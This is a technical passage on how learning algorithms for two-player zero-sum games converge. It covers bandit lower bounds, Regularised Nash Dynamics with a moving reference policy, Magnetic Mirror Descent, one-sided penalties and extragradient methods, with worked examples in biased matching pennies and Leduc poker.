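The convergence rates above assume that a player knows the expected payoff of every action. With bandit feedback, a player sees only the outcome of the action it took. Fiegel and colleagues prove that converging in the last iterate is then much harder than converging on average, using a family of 2×2 games. The row player loses 1 with the probability shown and otherwise loses nothing, and the column player gains whatever the row player loses:

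| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 2/3 − g | 1/3 + g |
| **Row plays 2** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The players do not know the number g, which lies between −1/12 and 1/12. The column player's equilibrium policy is an even mix for every g, but the row player's equilibrium probability of action 1 is 1/(2 − 6g), which ranges from 0.4 to 0.67, so the row player has to learn g.

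The row player can learn about g only from its own losses, and the column player's policy determines how informative they are. If the column player chooses action 1 with probability 1/2 + d, the row player's action 1 loses with probability 1/2 + d/3 − 2dg. At the column player's equilibrium, d = 0, every action loses with probability 1/2 whatever the value of g, so the losses give no information about g.

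To tell g from −g, the row player must detect a difference of 4dg in the probability of losing, which takes on the order of 1/(4dg)² rounds. With g = 1/12, this is about 36 rounds if the column player always chooses the same action (d = 1/2), but about 90,000 if d = 0.01. The row player therefore learns less from each round as the column player approaches its equilibrium.

Balancing the two players' errors gives the best rate. Suppose the column player's deviation d shrinks as t^(−q). The evidence about g after T rounds is then proportional to g²T^(1−2q), so the row player cannot detect values of g much smaller than T^(q−1/2), and its error is at least of that order. Both players can therefore converge at rate q only if q ≤ 1/2 − q, that is, q ≤ 1/4. This gives a lower bound of order T^(−1/4) on the root-mean-square NashConv. Averaged policies achieve T^(−1/2), so halving the error takes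 four times as many rounds with averaging and 16 times as many with a last-iterate method.

The argument depends on the row player never seeing the opponent's actions. If it saw them, it could estimate the whole payoff table at the faster rate and compute the equilibrium. The limit also depends on the error measure. For the mean NashConv, it is T^(−1/3), because the column player can then explore with large but rare deviations.

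Fiegel and colleagues match the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. In each round, each player mixes their policy slightly towards the reference, samples an action, and takes a multiplicative-weights step using the observed loss divided by the probability of that action. After t rounds, the expected D from the shifted equilibrium is at most 2(A + B)/(η²t), where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players.

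The trade-off is the same as before, except that the error from unfinished learning now shrinks as 1/(η√T) instead of exponentially. This error equals the shift, which is proportional to η, when η is of order T^(−1/4), and NashConv is then of the same order. For a 2×2 game with losses between 0 and 1, the proven bound on NashConv is about 5 × (4/T)^(1/4), which guarantees 0.1 after about 25 million rounds and 0.01 after about 250 billion.

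The method requires T in advance, because η depends on it. Earlier in the run, the guarantee at round t is of order T^(1/4)/√t, which is vacuous for the first √T rounds. The obvious remedy is to let η fall as t^(−1/4), but Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that this converges. The difficulty arises when an equilibrium policy leaves some actions unused, because the shifted equilibrium can then approach the original one too slowly.

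Fiegel and colleagues instead run the method in blocks, each roughly twice as long as the last and with a weaker penalty. Restarting from the uniform policy would lose the progress made, so the players keep using the old block's policies at first and switch to the new ones with a probability that rises to 1. This restores the T^(−1/4) rate at every round, up to logarithms. But the players must switch in the same rounds, which requires a shared random number. Whether any method can avoid this coordination remains an open question in their work.

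### Leduc poker in 2020

Before most of these guarantees existed, Perolat and colleagues weakened the penalty while training neural networks on Leduc poker, which has six cards and 936 information states. They lowered η exponentially from 1 to a target value, trying targets of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 and 0. A target of 0.05 gave the lowest NashConv, 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the best published result from Neural Fictitious Self-Play. The comparable deep reinforcement learning methods in OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms, did no better than 0.2.

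With low targets, training could diverge. An exponential decay to zero also leaves only a finite total penalty, so even exact learning would eventually start to cycle. Stopping the decay at 0.05 avoids this but permanently shifts the equilibrium. Measurements from 2026 likewise show exploitability rising again when η is too small.

The result was state of the art in 2020 for learning from sampled games, but later methods are much faster when the policy is a table and payoffs are exact. Sokota and colleagues report that the 2020 method's best tabular result on Leduc poker was an exploitability of about 0.08 after 200,000 iterations. Magnetic Mirror Descent reached the same exploitability in fewer than 1,000.

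## Recovering the equilibrium by moving the reference policy

Each reduction in η makes the next penalised game harder to solve. We can instead recover the original equilibrium by keeping η fixed and changing the reference policy μ. If μ were a fully mixed Nash equilibrium, the penalised game would have the same equilibrium at any η. We don't know that equilibrium in advance, but solving a penalised game gives policies closer to it than μ was, and we can use those policies as the next reference.

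Perolat and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2020, and it later became known as Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. It starts from a uniform reference μ₀ and repeats two steps in each round k:

1. Keep the reference at μₖ₋₁ and train until the policies reach the equilibrium of the penalised game.
2. Make that equilibrium the new reference, μₖ.

The training in step 1 is the inner loop, and repeating the rounds is the outer loop. The penalty strength η is the same in every round.

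### When the reference stops moving

Suppose a round returns the reference it started from, and that this reference gives every action positive probability. At the equilibrium of a penalised game, each player's payoff minus penalty is the same for every action. The penalty on action a is η log(π(a)/μ(a)), which is zero when the policy π equals the reference μ. Each player's actions therefore have equal payoffs in the original game, so neither player can gain by switching, and the reference is a Nash equilibrium of that game.

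In games with several moves, Perolat and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the fixed point were not a Nash equilibrium, some other policy would earn more at some information state. If the player moved a small fraction α of the way towards that policy, the payoff would rise in proportion to α, but the penalty would rise only in proportion to α², because the KL divergence is flat at its minimum. For small enough α, the player would gain in the penalised game too, so the fixed point could not have been that game's equilibrium.

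Without the condition on positive probabilities, a fixed point need not be an equilibrium. In biased matching pennies, suppose both references put probability 1 on action 1. The penalty for action 2 is then infinite, so each round returns the same reference, even though the column player could gain 2 by switching. A run that starts from the uniform policy never reaches such a point exactly, but it could in principle approach one.

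### Why every round brings the reference closer

The proof for matrix games needs only the equilibrium condition. As before, π⁰ is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, μ is the current reference, and π\* is the shifted equilibrium that will replace it. For player i, let Qᵢ(a) be the payoff of action a against the opponent's π\*. The condition is that

Qᵢ(a) − η log( πᵢ\*(a)/μᵢ(a) )

has the same value for every action. Multiply it by πᵢ⁰(a) − πᵢ\*(a) and sum over actions. These differences sum to zero, so the common value drops out:

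Σₐ ( πᵢ⁰(a) − πᵢ\*(a) ) Qᵢ(a) = η Σₐ ( πᵢ⁰(a) − πᵢ\*(a) ) log( πᵢ\*(a)/μᵢ(a) )

The right-hand side splits into KL divergences:

η [ KL(πᵢ⁰, μᵢ) − KL(πᵢ⁰, πᵢ\*) − KL(πᵢ\*, μᵢ) ]

The left-hand side is what player i would gain in the original game by switching from πᵢ\* to πᵢ⁰ while the opponent stayed at π\*. Adding the two players' gains, the values at π\* cancel because the game is zero-sum, which leaves

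G = V₁(π₁⁰, π₂\*) − V₁(π₁\*, π₂⁰)

G is never negative, because π⁰ guarantees each player at least its equilibrium payoff. With each divergence summed over both players, the result is

KL(π⁰, π\*) = KL(π⁰, μ) − KL(π\*, μ) − G/η

The distance from the Nash equilibrium to the reference therefore falls in each round by at least the KL divergence between the new reference and the old one. If π⁰ is interior, G is zero and the distance falls by exactly that divergence.

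The distance can't go below zero, so the falls can't add up to more than the starting distance, and the steps between successive references must shrink to zero. Perolat and colleagues then use continuity to prove that the distance itself goes to zero. The fall in a round depends continuously on the reference, and it is positive unless the reference is already an equilibrium. If the distance stayed above some positive level forever, the falls would have a positive minimum, and enough rounds would push the distance below zero.

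The proof of the inequality covers all monotone games, including those with several moves and hidden information, when the penalty is reach-weighted. With the plain penalty, which is more practical for sampled games, the same algebra weights each information state by the opponent's current probability of reaching it. Those weights change from round to round, so the decreases no longer add up to a single decreasing distance, and the theorem doesn't cover the plain penalty.

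### Five rounds in biased matching pennies

With a uniform start, the log-odds of the new reference equal the log-odds of the old one plus the payoff difference divided by η. At η = 1 the first five rounds are:

| Round | Row plays 1 | Column plays 1 | KL from Nash to reference | KL between successive references | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.528 | – | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.092 | 0.436 | 0.45 |
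| 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

Round 1 gives the shifted equilibrium from the earlier sections. By round 5, both probabilities are within 0.013 of 11/13, although η has not changed.

The KL distance falls every round, as the proof requires, but NashConv more than doubles between rounds 2 and 3 because the loss from an error depends on its direction as well as its size. If the row player plays action 1 too often by an amount d, it can lose 11d, but if it plays action 1 too rarely by d, it loses only 2d. The reverse holds for the column player. In round 2 both players err in the direction that loses less, and NashConv is 2 × 0.011 + 2 × 0.068 = 0.16. In round 3 the row player plays action 1 too often, and NashConv is 11 × 0.033 + 2 × 0.028 =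 0.42, even though the two errors add up to less than before.

The players cross sides because each round rotates their errors as well as shrinking them. The two players' errors in log-odds can be plotted as a point in the plane. Near the equilibrium, each round at η = 1 rotates this point by about 59 degrees and roughly halves its distance from the centre. The point therefore spirals inwards, passing in turn through directions where an error of a given size raises NashConv a little and directions where it raises it a lot. NashConv in this game is still at most 11 times the square root of the KL distance, which limits it to 1.0 in round 3 and 0.27 in round 5.

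Kubicek and colleagues bound how much exploitability can rise from one reference to the next in any matrix game. If the current reference has exploitability ε, the KL divergence from it to the next reference is at most ε/η, and the next reference's exploitability is at most ε plus a term proportional to √(ε/η). Stopping at the first increase in NashConv could therefore be too early. In the table, that would mean stopping at round 2, although NashConv, which is still higher three rounds later, eventually gets arbitrarily close to zero.

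### An old method in a new setting

The proximal point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970, uses the same idea. To minimise a convex function f that is hard to minimise directly, it repeatedly minimises f(x) plus a multiple of the squared distance from x to the previous answer. Each subproblem is better behaved than the original, and the added term vanishes once the answers stop changing. Rockafellar extended the method in 1976 to a class of problems that includes zero-sum games. R-NaD is the proximal point method with a KL divergence in place of the squared distance.

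Seen this way, a round is also a familiar learning step. Solving the equilibrium condition for the new reference gives

μₖ(a) ∝ μₖ₋₁(a) exp( Qₖ(a)/η )

This is multiplicative weights with step size 1/η, except that Qₖ measures payoffs against the opponent's new policy instead of its old one. Play converges because of this change. Near the equilibrium of the running example, an ordinary step of size s multiplies the KL distance by 1 + (ωs)², with ω = 22/13 ≈ 1.69, while a step against the opponent's new policy divides the distance by the same number. In continuous time the distance stays constant. At η = 1 the divisor is 3.86, close to the last ratio in the table.

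The previous section showed that no program can take such a step directly, because each player's new policy depends on the other's. The inner loop computes the step instead. Extragradient methods approximate it with a single trial step, whereas R-NaD solves the whole penalised game.

The proof also shows how the moving reference relates to a weaker penalty. Put any fixed policy b in place of πᵢ⁰ in the algebra above. The gain from playing b against the opponent's μₖ is then at most

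η [ KL(b, μₖ₋₁) − KL(b, μₖ) ]

Over K rounds the intermediate terms cancel, so the gains add up to at most η KL(b, μ₀), which is at most η log n if μ₀ is uniform. The average of the K references therefore has a NashConv of at most η(log M + log N)/K, where the players have M and N actions. A single game with the much weaker penalty strength η/K has the same guarantee, but moving the reference keeps the stability of the stronger penalty in every inner game.

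### Choosing η and the length of the inner loop

A large η makes each inner game easy, but it also keeps the solution close to the old reference, so the outer loop advances slowly. In the running example the two effects are mirror images. Near the equilibrium, a step of Magnetic Mirror Descent with the best step size divides the inner error D by 1 + (η/ω)², and a full round divides the distance to the Nash equilibrium by 1 + (ω/η)². Reducing each of them a hundredfold takes:

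| η | Inner steps per round | Rounds | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,300 | 1 | about 1,300 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 1.7 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| 10 | 2 | 164 | 328 |

The best strength here is close to ω, but any value within a factor of a few works nearly as well. This tolerance is very useful because nobody knows ω in practice.

Moving the reference also takes far fewer steps than weakening the penalty in this game. To guarantee a NashConv of 0.01 with a fixed uniform reference, Magnetic Mirror Descent needed about 170,000 steps even at the best step size. With η = 1 and a moving reference, about ten rounds, or a few hundred steps in total, bring the distance low enough for the same guarantee. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the moving reference, because the fast rate is local and depends on the equilibrium being interior.

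If the inner loop stops too early, the method can fail to converge. With one step per round, the reference equals the current policy at every update, so the penalty is always zero and the method reduces to multiplicative weights with a slightly smaller step, which spirals outwards. For η = 1 and a step size of 0.1, near the equilibrium, five or fewer steps per round still spiral outwards, six barely converge, and twenty reduce the distance to the equilibrium about fourfold per round. Running the inner loop much longer than that gains little, since each round's solution only serves as the reference for the next.

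The remaining choice is how to switch reference policies. At the end of round 1 in the running example, the penalties under the old reference favour the row player's action 2 over action 1 by 0.73. An abrupt switch removes this advantage all at once. This is harmless for exact learners, but a program that estimates action values from samples must relearn them under the new rewards.

Perolat and colleagues soften the switch in their neural-network experiments by interpolating between the old reward and the new one. Over the first half of each interval, the weight on the new reward rises linearly from 0 to 1, and for the second half the program uses the new reward alone. Since the penalty is linear in log μ, interpolating the rewards is the same as using a geometric mixture of the two references, proportional to μₖ₋₁(a)^(1−w) μₖ(a)^w when the new reward has weight w. (In a game with several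 moves, this holds up to a constant at each information state.)

On Leduc poker they changed the reference every 75,000 steps in runs of up to 4 million steps, enough for about 53 references. With η constant, learning converged even for very high values of η, where a fixed reference would have left a large shift in the equilibrium. They regard this robustness to η as a considerable advantage, although their best reported result on Leduc came from lowering η. DeepNash later used the moving reference at a much larger scale.

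### Equilibria that leave some actions unused

The 2020 theorem proves convergence only when all the Nash equilibria are interior, meaning that they give every action positive probability. This condition excludes most games of interest. In poker, for example, a good player never makes certain plays. Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without the condition.

The inequality still holds, because its derivation never used an interior π⁰, but the continuity argument fails at references that give some actions zero probability. Suppose the column player can either pass or challenge. If it passes, nobody wins anything. If it challenges, the row player wins 1 if it has prepared and loses 1 if it has not. At equilibrium the column player always passes and the row player prepares at least half the time. If the reference has the column player always passing but the row player preparing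 only 10% of the time, the penalised game returns the same reference. The distance to equilibrium therefore does not fall, even though the column player could gain 0.8 by challenging.

If the reference instead gives challenging a probability of one in a million, the method escapes, but slowly. At η = 1 the log-odds of challenging rise by about 0.8 per round, so the row player's policy barely moves for a dozen rounds, until challenges are frequent enough to make the row player prepare. A reference that has almost stopped moving is therefore weak evidence of an equilibrium.

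*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states a convergence theorem for moving references in matrix games, with no condition on the equilibrium. But its proof takes the smallest decrease over a set that includes references like the one above, where the decrease is zero. The proof also differentiates KL(μ, π), the penalty behind mutation, although the paper defines its game with KL(π, μ).

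The conclusion still holds for matrix games, by a different argument. Every matrix game has an equilibrium π⁰ in which each unused action earns strictly less than the actions in use. For this π⁰, the term G is at least a fixed constant times the probability that the new reference puts on the unused actions. The sum of G/η over all rounds cannot exceed the starting distance, so that probability goes to zero.

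The actions that π⁰ does use keep probabilities bounded away from zero, since otherwise the distance would grow. The steps between references shrink to zero, so the payoffs of these actions become equal in the limit. The distance to every equilibrium also falls, which prevents the references from moving back and forth between two different limits.

The last step is to rule out a limit at which some unused action would earn more than the others, as challenging does in the example. Such an action's log-probability would eventually rise in every round, which contradicts its probability going to zero. The limit is therefore a Nash equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, the one the method reaches depends on the initial reference.

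For games with several moves, the conjecture of Perolat and colleagues does not follow from this argument as it stands.

### Rates with exact and noisy feedback

None of these results gives a general rate of convergence. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, obtain one by replacing the KL divergence with a squared distance, both in the penalty and in the term that keeps each policy near the previous one. They reset the reference, which they call the slingshot strategy, to the current policy after a fixed number of steps. A squared distance stays finite when the reference gives an action zero probability, so an action whose probability has fallen to zero can return, and the theorem doesn't need an interior equilibrium. The theorem covers all smooth monotone games, not only matrix games.

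With squared distances, the same reasoning as in the proof above shows that the squared distance to the equilibrium falls in each round by at least the squared length of the step. After K rounds, the typical step length is therefore at most a constant divided by √K. Abe and colleagues show that the gap function, which equals NashConv in a zero-sum matrix game, is at most proportional to the step length plus the error left by the inner loop. The inner loop converges exponentially, so a number of inner-loop steps proportional to ln T is enough for each round, and the final policy after T steps in total has a gap of order ln T/√T.

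The step size can stay constant, but it must be below 2η/(3η² + 8L²), where L measures how fast the payoffs change with the policies. In biased matching pennies L is 10.11, so the step size must be below about 0.0024 when η = 1.

Extragradient and optimistic methods converge at a rate of 1/√T without a penalty, and an accelerated optimistic method reaches 1/T, so the moving reference isn't the fastest option when payoffs are exact. Its advantage appears when feedback is noisy, meaning each player sees its payoffs plus random errors with zero mean and bounded variance. In earlier experiments with such noise, optimistic multiplicative weights circled the equilibrium without converging. Abe and colleagues prove that the moving-reference method still converges, with a gap of order ln T/T^(1/10).

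That rate is very slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many steps. The guarantee covers a wide class of games, and faster rates are possible in matrix games, where Fiegel and colleagues reach T^(−1/4) with a KL penalty and a weakening η, even though each player sees only its own outcomes. In simulations of two games made up of pairwise zero-sum contests, the method of Abe and colleagues did much better than plain and optimistic multiplicative weights, with and without noise.

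A separate line of work applies the moving reference to regret matching, the learning rule inside CFR. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always choosing it, and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. A large part of its appeal is that it has no step size to tune. However, its policies often give some actions zero probability, and a KL penalty against such a reference can be infinite, so the penalty is again a squared distance.

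Meng and colleagues introduced this combination in 2023 for the variants RM+ and CFR+. They proved that the current policy converges in the limit, but did not prove a convergence rate. According to *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*, the method is very sensitive to its settings. Programmers choose the penalty weight by hand and keep it fixed, often outside the range the theory covers, and learning can then converge slowly, oscillate or stall.

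The 2025 work extends the proof to a wider family of regret-matching rules and adds a rate of 1/√T for the best iterate, meaning the best policy played so far. This is weaker than a rate for the last iterate, because a program has to measure exploitability to know which policy was best. An adaptive version adjusts the choice of reference policy, the weight of the penalty, and how quickly old regrets fade during the run. In the paper's experiments, this version converged faster than existing methods on matrix games and games with several moves. The abstract also claims linear convergence, but the introduction lists only the best-iterate rate and convergence in the limit as proved.

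### What is proved for Magnetic Mirror Descent

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether Magnetic Mirror Descent reaches a Nash equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý write that it is guaranteed only to reach a quantal response equilibrium, so its exploitability stays above zero, whereas R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium. Kubicek and colleagues, including Lisý, write that for matrix games and for policies in sequence form, both methods eventually converge to a Nash equilibrium if the reference slowly follows the policy or η shrinks.

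Holeček and Lisý are right if the reference policy is fixed, because Magnetic Mirror Descent then solves a single penalised game, whose equilibrium generally differs from that of the original game.

Magnetic Mirror Descent also reaches a Nash equilibrium in matrix games if the reference policy is reset to the solution of each penalised game. The theorem of Sokota and colleagues guarantees that the inner loop converges. The inequality above covers the outer loop, which depends only on the solution of each penalised game and not on the algorithm that found it. Wang and colleagues combine these results and add a theorem for inner games solved only approximately. In a matrix game, R-NaD is therefore the outer loop, and Magnetic Mirror Descent is one possible inner loop.

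If the reference trails the policy, moving a little at every step, neither theorem applies, because no penalised game is ever solved. Sokota and colleagues tested this version on the same four small games as the weakening penalty, keeping η and the step size constant. The current policy converged, and the comparison with CFR and CFR+ gave much the same result as it had for the weakening penalty.

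In continuous time, a short calculation supports that result for matrix games. Let the reference follow the policy at speed κ, so that dμ/dt = κ(π − μ), and let the policy follow the penalised replicator dynamics. Summed over both players, KL(π⁰, π) changes at a rate of at most

η [ KL(π⁰, μ) − KL(π⁰, π) − KL(π, μ) ]

and KL(π⁰, μ) changes at a rate of at most

κ [ KL(π⁰, π) − KL(π⁰, μ) ]

Multiply the second by η/κ and add it to the first, and everything cancels except −η KL(π, μ). The combined quantity

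KL(π⁰, π) + (η/κ) KL(π⁰, μ)

therefore falls until the policy and the reference agree. They can stay in agreement only if neither is moving, and if the equilibrium is interior this happens only at a Nash equilibrium. The result holds for any speed κ. A program takes finite steps, though, and as the inner-loop example showed, a reference that follows too closely then brings back the outward spiral.

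The proofs leave a larger gap for games with several moves. The usual method there updates each information state separately, and Sokota and colleagues do not prove that it converges, even with a fixed reference policy. Kubicek and colleagues report that Kalogiannis and Farina have recently extended the convergence guarantees to policies updated this way.

Wang and colleagues apply the moving reference to language models, in the preference game that Zhang and colleagues also study. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they see the penalised equilibrium as a distortion of people's preferences, and replace the reference with the current model after each round of self-play.

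They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to give safer answers and used a separate model to score the harm in its responses, with lower scores meaning less harm. The score fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 over three rounds. A version without self-play reached −4.18. Putting the penalty in the reward instead of the loss, which they describe as equivalent in theory, gave only −4.81 after three rounds. These scores measure harm, not distance from equilibrium, so they show that repeated rounds helped but not whether the model approached the equilibrium of the original game.

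### When the reference should stay put

When the reference moves, the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to a fixed reference, which is a disadvantage if the program is solving only an approximation of the real game. Kubicek and colleagues study programs that keep learning during play. These programs start from a pretrained policy and solve the rest of the game again at each decision, assuming that the opponent's earlier moves followed that policy.

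In a version of matching pennies where matching on tails pays double, a player who believes the opponent chose heads with probability exactly 2/3 is indifferent between heads and tails. If that belief is even slightly wrong, one choice looks better, and a program that solves the smaller game exactly will always pick that choice. An opponent who does not behave as assumed can then exploit the program badly.

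A moving reference leads to this outcome because the outer loop removes the shift and converges to the solution of the smaller game. In the experiments, which also included rock-paper-scissors, the policies began close to the equilibrium, with exploitability below 0.02. They drifted towards a best response to the assumed opponent when the reference moved, but stayed near the equilibrium when it was fixed at the trained policy, because the penalty then outweighed the small apparent gains.

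## Penalising only one player, or neither

Weakening the penalty and moving the reference both undo a shift that the penalty has caused. If the penalty applies to only one player, that player's policy often does not shift. Other methods leave the rewards unchanged and rely on the update rule for convergence.

### A kink at the equilibrium

Suppose that in biased matching pennies only the row player is penalised, by η KL(π, μ) with a uniform μ. The column player's only aim is then to minimise the row player's payoff, so the row player should maximise its worst-case payoff minus its penalty.

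If the column player always plays action 1, the row player earns 2x − 1. If it always plays action 2, the row player earns 10 − 11x. The row player's worst case is the smaller of these payoffs. It rises with slope 2 until x = 11/13 and then falls with slope −11, so its graph has a kink at the equilibrium.

The penalty is smooth, and its slope at x = 11/13 is η log(5.5) = 1.705η. Subtracting the penalty leaves a slope of 2 − 1.705η to the left of the kink and −11 − 1.705η to the right. The peak stays at the kink while the left slope is positive, so the row player's policy is exactly 11/13 for every η up to about 1.17. When both players were penalised at η = 1, the policy moved to 0.675.

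For the column player, the steep and shallow sides are swapped. The penalty has to overcome a slope of 11 before the player's policy moves, so the threshold is 11/1.705, or about 6.45.

The shift has not vanished, because the other player now absorbs all of it. At η = 1 the equilibria are:

| Who pays the penalty | Row plays 1 | Column plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Row only | 0.846 | 0.977 |
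| Column only | 0.715 | 0.846 |
| Both | 0.675 | 0.902 |

The row player's penalty makes action 1 less attractive to it. The column player compensates by playing action 1 more often, until the row player is indifferent again at 11/13. This raises the column player's probability of action 1 by 0.131η. That probability can rise by at most 2/13, a limit it reaches at η = 1.17, the same threshold as before.

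### The general result

Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, prove that such a threshold exists in every zero-sum matrix game, and in every game with several moves when each policy is written in sequence form. Their penalty is (η/2) Σₐ π(a)², which in a matrix game equals η/2 times the squared distance from the uniform policy, plus a constant.

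The proof starts from a result in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020). For some constant α > 0 that depends on the game, a policy at distance d from the nearest equilibrium policy has a worst-case payoff at least αd below the value of the game, so the kink has a minimum steepness in every direction.

Let d be the distance from the penalised player's optimal policy to the nearest equilibrium policy, and let B be the largest length that a policy can have as a vector. Moving to that equilibrium policy would raise the worst-case payoff by at least αd, and it would raise the penalty by at most ηBd − ηd²/2. The move cannot be profitable, because the policy was already optimal. So αd is at most ηBd − ηd²/2, which gives

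d ≤ 2 max( 0, B − α/η )

The right-hand side is zero whenever η is at most α/B. In a matrix game B is 1, and for the row player in the running example α is √2, so the theorem guarantees an unchanged policy up to η = √2, or about 1.41. The kink argument gives the exact threshold for this penalty, 26/9 or about 2.89, which is about twice the theorem's bound.

Abe and colleagues illustrate the result with a biased rock-paper-scissors game in which one win is worth 3 and the other two are worth 1. The equilibrium strategy is (1/5, 3/5, 1/5), and the penalised player's policy stays there for every penalty strength η below 2.5. As before, the limit arises because the opponent's policy moves to (0.2 + 0.08η, 0.6, 0.2 − 0.08η), and its last entry reaches zero at η = 2.5.

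When the squared penalty applies to both players, a player's equilibrium policy stays unchanged only by coincidence, if at all. They prove that if the game has a unique interior equilibrium in which neither player randomises uniformly, each player's penalised policy can match its original one at no more than one value of η, and in a symmetric game like this one at none. In the running example, the column player's return to 11/13 at η ≈ 2.64 was the same kind of coincidence under the KL penalty.

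Using squared distance matters when an equilibrium leaves actions unused. The slope of the KL penalty is infinite where an action has probability zero, so no kink is steep enough to offset it, and the policy moves for every positive η. The KL version is exact only when the penalised player has an equilibrium policy that uses all its actions. The squared penalty has a finite slope everywhere, so it does not need this condition.

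### Learning with one penalty

It isn't obvious that learning should still converge, since the unpenalised player has nothing to damp its movements. In the derivation of dD/dt for the KL penalty, only the row player's divergences remain:

dD/dt = −η [ KL(π₁\*, π₁) + KL(π₁, π₁\*) ]

This is zero whenever the row player is at its equilibrium policy, even if the column player is not. But the column player's error then gives the row player an incentive to change its policy, and D starts falling again at once. Near the equilibrium of the running example, D falls at an average rate of η for penalty strengths up to about 1, which is half the rate with two penalties.

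Abe and colleagues prove convergence for discrete gradient steps in which the penalised player moves first and the other player responds to its new policy. For any fixed η and any step size up to η/(η² + ‖R‖²), where ‖R‖ is the spectral norm of the payoff matrix, the squared distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. This factor depends on another constant of the game and can be very close to 1. In the running example, the bound allows a step size of up to about 0.01 at η = 1.

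Each run gives a correct policy for only one player. The column player's 0.977 in the table is not an equilibrium policy of the original game, so finding one takes a second run with the roles reversed. The two runs together can still take few steps. With multiplicative weights for the unpenalised player, Magnetic Mirror Descent for the other, the best step sizes and a start near the equilibrium, the row player's run reduces D a hundredfold in about 15 steps at η = 1, and the column player's run does so in about 11 at η = 4. The best moving-reference setting took 49 steps.

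Nobody knows the threshold in advance, so a parameter-free version searches for it. It starts from any strength η, solves both one-sided games approximately, and measures the NashConv of the two good policies together. If this is above the target ε, it halves η and continues from the current policies. Once η is below the threshold, no further halving is needed however small ε is, so the total number of steps grows as log(1/ε). In the halving scheme of Liu and colleagues, which penalises both players, the number of steps grows as 1/ε.

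The threshold can be very small, though. In a 3×3 game with γ, 2γ and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the worst-case payoff is nearly flat in some directions when γ is small. At γ = 0.01 the policy is exact only up to η = 0.058, and the threshold goes to zero as γ does. On such games the search can take longer than the two-sided method.

The experiments on games with several moves use a different squared penalty that decomposes by information state, and no convergence proof covers it. On Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-sided Liar's Dice and two versions of the card game Goofspiel, the method was at least as fast as optimistic methods and two-sided penalties, counting the updates of both runs. It also beat the averaged policies of several CFR variants on most of these games, but not on Leduc poker. The penalty strengths were tuned separately for each game and ranged from 0.0001 to 0.05,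 so using the method on a new game would probably still require some tuning.

### Predicting instead of penalising

Optimistic and extragradient methods reach the original equilibrium without any penalty. Earlier they appeared as faster ways to solve a penalised game, but they go back to work on the unpenalised problem by Korpelevich (1976) and Popov (1980). Optimistic multiplicative weights uses the update

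πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ πₜ(a) exp( τ [ 2Qₜ(a) − Qₜ₋₁(a) ] )

which extrapolates the latest change in payoffs one step ahead. Extragradient uses its trial step for the same purpose.

Near an interior equilibrium of a two-by-two game, a plain multiplicative-weights step multiplies the KL distance by 1 + θ, and an extragradient step multiplies it by 1 − θ + θ², where θ = (ωτ)² and ω = 22/13 in the running example. The best choice for extragradient is θ = 1/2, which cuts the distance by a quarter per step, or by a factor of about 100 in 16 steps, with two payoff evaluations per step. So this game doesn't need a penalty when payoffs are exact.

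*Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* proves that optimistic gradient steps, which use squared distance where the update above uses KL, converge exponentially in every matrix game. For the multiplicative-weights version, proofs of exponential rates assumed a unique equilibrium. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proves convergence without that assumption for a small enough constant step, but gives no rate. The missing step, found with help from ChatGPT, was to show that at any limit of the policies an unused action cannot earn more than the ones in use.

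Exponential rates for these methods also include a constant that depends on the game. Fiegel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that several optimistic methods cannot guarantee even a 1/T rate for the last iterate without such a constant.

### What noise does to prediction

Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, show how badly extragradient can fail when payoffs are noisy. In their example one player picks a number θ, the other picks φ, and the payoff is θφ, so the equilibrium is at zero. If the noise has variance σ², each step of size τ turns the mean squared distance E from equilibrium into

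(1 − τ² + τ⁴) E + (τ² + τ⁴) σ²

For small steps, the method removes a fraction τ² of the distance and adds τ²σ² of noise. Shrinking the step reduces both by the same proportion, so the distance settles at about σ² instead of going to zero. The paper proves that no schedule of step sizes makes this version converge, however small the noise.

With a penalty, each step removes a share of the distance proportional to ητ, while the noise still adds τ²σ². The two effects balance at a distance of order τσ²/η, which vanishes as the step shrinks. This is the strongest argument for keeping a penalty when payoffs come from sampled games.

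It is not conclusive, because extragradient has a remedy too. Hsieh and colleagues make the trial step larger than the real step, for instance t^(−0.1) and t^(−0.9). The distance removed is then proportional to the product of the two sizes, and the noise mostly to the square of the real step's size, so the noise shrinks faster. On problems like θφ the squared distance falls as 1/t. That analysis has no probability constraints, so it doesn't directly cover policies.

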